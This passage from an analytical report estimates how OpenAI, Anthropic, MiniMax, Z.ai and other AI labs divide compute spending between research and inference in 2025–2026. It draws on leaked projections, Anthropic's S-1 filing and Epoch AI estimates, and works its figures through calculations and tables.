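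The $45 billion is close to Brockman's $50 billion, but the two figures measure different things, because cash burn is what remains after customers' payments have covered part of the bills. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives expected revenue of $35 billion, so OpenAI would pay out a total of roughly $80 billion if it collected that revenue in cash during the year. Burn can also be far below expenses. In 2025 OpenAI burned about $8 billion, far less than its operating loss of $20.92 billion, partly because it paid staff in shares and still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

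The operating loss also depends on which expenses are included. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it lost more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Dina gives about $13.5 billion including share-based pay.

Brockman's $50 billion covers both developing models and serving users. The 2024 investor documents projected $15 billion for training and research in 2026, but that figure is now out of date, because it would leave $35 billion for inference, as much as OpenAI's entire expected revenue. If inference's share of compute spending stayed between 37% and 45%, OpenAI would spend $18–23 billion on inference in 2026 and $27–32 billion on R&D compute.

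## Anthropic and other labs: leaks, forecasts and filings

Leaked figures for Anthropic also put inference at about 40% of compute spending in 2025. Wallstreetcn's *Is it difficult to make money with AI?* (2026) summarises a January 2026 report by The Information on projections the company had made a month earlier. Anthropic expected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, training costs of about $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%. It had earlier hoped for a margin of 50%, but running its models for paying customers on Google's and Amazon's servers cost 23% more than planned.

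The cost of serving those customers follows from the margin:

$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

$2.7 billion ÷ ($2.7 billion + $4.1 billion) = 40%

Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion in the same way, and called its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". It assumed that the $4.1 billion covers all R&D compute and that the $2.7 billion is all inference. The second assumption is not quite right, because Anthropic also deducts other costs of selling its products, according to Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026).

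The size of the overrun hints at how large those other costs were. Anthropic had earlier forecast revenue of about $4.7 billion, and a 50% margin on that would mean a cost of revenue of $2.35 billion. The increase to $2.7 billion is 15%, not 23%. If the revenue and margin forecasts belonged to one plan and the other costs came in on target, inference cost only about $1.9 billion and its share was 31%. But that would leave $800 million for costs such as customer support and payment fees, which seems like too much, so the two forecasts may come from different plans.

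Including free users would add only $90 million of inference, based on The Information's calculation that it would lower the margin to about 38%. Customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds could add much more. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that counting the chips cloud providers use to run Claude for those customers would raise Anthropic's total compute by roughly 25%. At the same price per chip, that would add another $1.7 billion of inference and raise inference's share to 52%.

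The January report also put OpenAI's training compute at $9.4 billion and its margin at 46% after the cost of serving both paying and free users. With revenue of $13 billion, the same method gives an inference share of 43%. OpenAI's audited accounts later showed a lower gross margin and much more research spending than outsiders had expected, so the close match with Anthropic's 40% may be partly coincidence.

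### The April 2026 forecasts

In April 2026, The Wall Street Journal published forecasts from confidential documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had shown to investors. The forecast of $121 billion for OpenAI in 2028 covers only computing power for research, according to the Korean technology outlet Digital Today, so inference spending would be additional. *OpenAI vs Anthropic* (2026), a commentary on the Journal's charts in the newsletter AI After Hours, gives most of the other numbers.

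| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research compute in 2028 | $121 billion | roughly $30 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute in 2028, leaving out training | $1.60 | $2.10 |
| Profit before training costs | small profit in 2026 | profit in 2026 in the best case |
| Profit after training costs | 2030s | 2028–2029 |

The newsletter is not always reliable. It says OpenAI spent $25 billion on training in 2025, more than the company's entire audited research expense for that year, including staff costs.

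AI After Hours reports that both companies expected inference to fall as a share of revenue, but it gives no yearly figures. The revenue ratios allow a rough test of whether OpenAI's inference spending would overtake training by 2028. At $1.60 of revenue per dollar of inference, OpenAI would need $194 billion in revenue for inference to match the $121 billion for research. It expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, which would reach $140 billion in 2028 if it doubled each year. Research would then still be the larger cost, with inference at about 42% of the two combined.

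Anthropic's crossing point is much lower, at $63 billion of revenue, and its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at $68 billion a year. Inference would therefore overtake training by 2028 if Anthropic kept its training costs near $30 billion, but it now looks doubtful that they will stay that low. The Information reported earlier that OpenAI planned to spend about $235 billion on training and running models through 2028, and Anthropic less than a third of that, or under $78 billion. Anthropic has since signed contracts under which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months to September 2027 alone, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

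OpenAI's forecasts seem to have changed too. Claw Times, crediting Digital Today, puts OpenAI's research compute at roughly $30 billion in 2026. Adding the $121 billion for 2028 makes $151 billion, which would leave only $84 billion of the $235 billion for research in 2027 and for all inference, so the $235 billion probably comes from an older plan.

The $30 billion figure is third-hand, but it is consistent with what Greg Brockman said in court about OpenAI spending $50 billion on compute in 2026. Subtracting it from the $50 billion leaves $20 billion, or 40%, for inference.

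Anthropic's profit forecast was out of date within months. The company made an operating profit of $974 million after training costs in the second quarter of 2026, but returned to a loss of $567 million in the third.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's S-1 gave outsiders their first audited accounts of the company, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter of 2026. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. EconoTimes and Sacra give the same expense for other periods, and the remaining quarters can be calculated by subtraction.

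| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $1.16 billion | $2.01 |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.38 billion | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | $2.04 billion | $1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | $3.39 billion | $4.73 billion | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $5.56 billion | $11.56 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion | $16.96 billion | $0.58 |

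The 2025 total is about $530 million, or 8%, above the $6.8 billion in the leak. That is fairly close for a projection Anthropic made before the year ended, and the leaked revenue was within 2% of the audited figure. The inference share was 44% if the whole difference was inference, or 37% if it was all R&D compute. Some of the difference may be neither, since the filing's line also covers "infrastructure".

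Combining the leak with the filing also gives a rough figure for 2024. Deep News reports revenue of $381 million and a gross margin of −94%, so cost of revenue was about $740 million. A third of $7.33 billion is $2.4 billion, which makes the inference share about 30%. The same method gives 37% for 2025, so inference seems to have grown faster than R&D compute as Anthropic's sales grew rapidly.

An auditor can confirm that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute without saying anything about what the chips did. The total would be the same if Anthropic had used every chip for research. It does set a ceiling, though. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and took in $33.2 billion. If serving customers had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, as the leak implied for 2025, inference alone would have cost $19.9 billion, more than the whole line. Serving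 customers must have become cheaper relative to revenue, but the inference share depends heavily on how much cheaper:

| Inference cost per dollar of revenue | Inference cost, first nine months of 2026 | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $13.3 billion | 71% |
| 30 cents | $10.0 billion | 53% |
| 20 cents | $6.6 billion | 35% |

The expense line doesn't show which row is closest to the actual split. Downing reports that the partly estimated split in the S-1 assigns most of Anthropic's compute to R&D. If R&D took more than half of compute spending in the first half of 2026, inference cost Anthropic less than about 27 cents per dollar of revenue. That would be less than half the 2025 cost implied by the leak.

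Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) it processes for customers and what each costs. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing omits both figures, as well as how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. They compare AI labs with oil and gas producers, which must report their output and average cost per barrel under common definitions.

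The inference share of compute spending also depends on whether expensive chips are assigned to customers or researchers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term compute and a charge for matching donations. Suppose the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour and each group used half of all the chip-hours. Charging both groups the average price gives an inference share of 50%. Assigning the expensive chips to customers raises it to 63%, and assigning them to researchers lowers it to 37%.

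Price cuts also affect the ratio of compute to revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. The rise from 48 to 58 cents of compute per dollar of revenue therefore doesn't show that Anthropic shifted chips toward either research or customers. All the 2026 figures are unaudited.

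### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published more detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took figures for R&D and inference compute from their listing documents, and Denain and Wu estimated how much of the R&D compute went to final training runs.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute |
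|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |

The low inference shares probably have a lot to do with low sales, since a lab with few customers has little inference to pay for. MiniMax spent 2.7 times its revenue on R&D compute and Z.ai almost seven times, while Anthropic's leaked training costs for 2025 were slightly below its revenue. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures are therefore a poor guide to the split between training and inference at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they are more useful for showing what R&D compute is used for.

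For the last column, Denain and Wu used 12 months of spending for each lab and, as Epoch AI had done for OpenAI, matched it to models released one quarter later. They ran 50,000 simulations of the training costs with different chip prices and utilisation rates. The result for MiniMax depends a good deal on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run they put at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. (They call this a lower bound, since they left the research behind Hailuo in the total.)

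If labs behind the frontier can skip many experiments, as some argue, they should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, especially since Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which a competitor can use as training data. Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit, as it is close to the roughly 10% that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question, and the effect of one video model on MiniMax's result is another reason for caution.

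The two Epoch AI analyses also give inconsistent figures for MiniMax. Denain and Wu give $141 million of R&D compute for the 12 months to September 2025, slightly less than the table's $142 million for the last nine of those months, so at least one figure or its dates must be wrong. If the 12-month total is too low, final runs took less than 22.6% of it. For Z.ai, Denain and Wu's total of $216 million counts only computing services bought from other companies, not hardware that Z.ai owns or leases, so the true share for final runs is probably a little below 12.3%.

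None of this changes the finding that final runs are a minority of R&D compute. MiniMax's final runs would have to cost more than twice the central estimate to reach half of its R&D compute spending.

### xAI, Google and Meta

Epoch AI has estimated how many chips xAI, Google and Meta can use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It gives no split between R&D and inference for any of them.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, had the equivalent of perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, mostly in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Forlini reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX now cover up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. An analyst trying to work out xAI's split from SpaceX's costs would first have to remove the chips that work for Anthropic, or the same computing could count once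 at each company.

Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, more than any other company. It says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running its own model, Gemini, for businesses and renting chips to outside customers. The other half goes to its AI lab, DeepMind, and internal uses such as recommending content. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's research and the inference for its models together use slightly less than half of the total. These figures split Google's compute by business, so they don't show how DeepMind divides its share between research and answering users.

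Outside estimates suggest that Meta divided its chips in a similar way in mid-2025, with about half going to advanced AI models and half to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks the share for advanced AI may have grown since then, because Meta made that work a priority in late 2025 and promised its AI lab a very large supply of compute. Meta also signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so it will eventually use much more than it owns.
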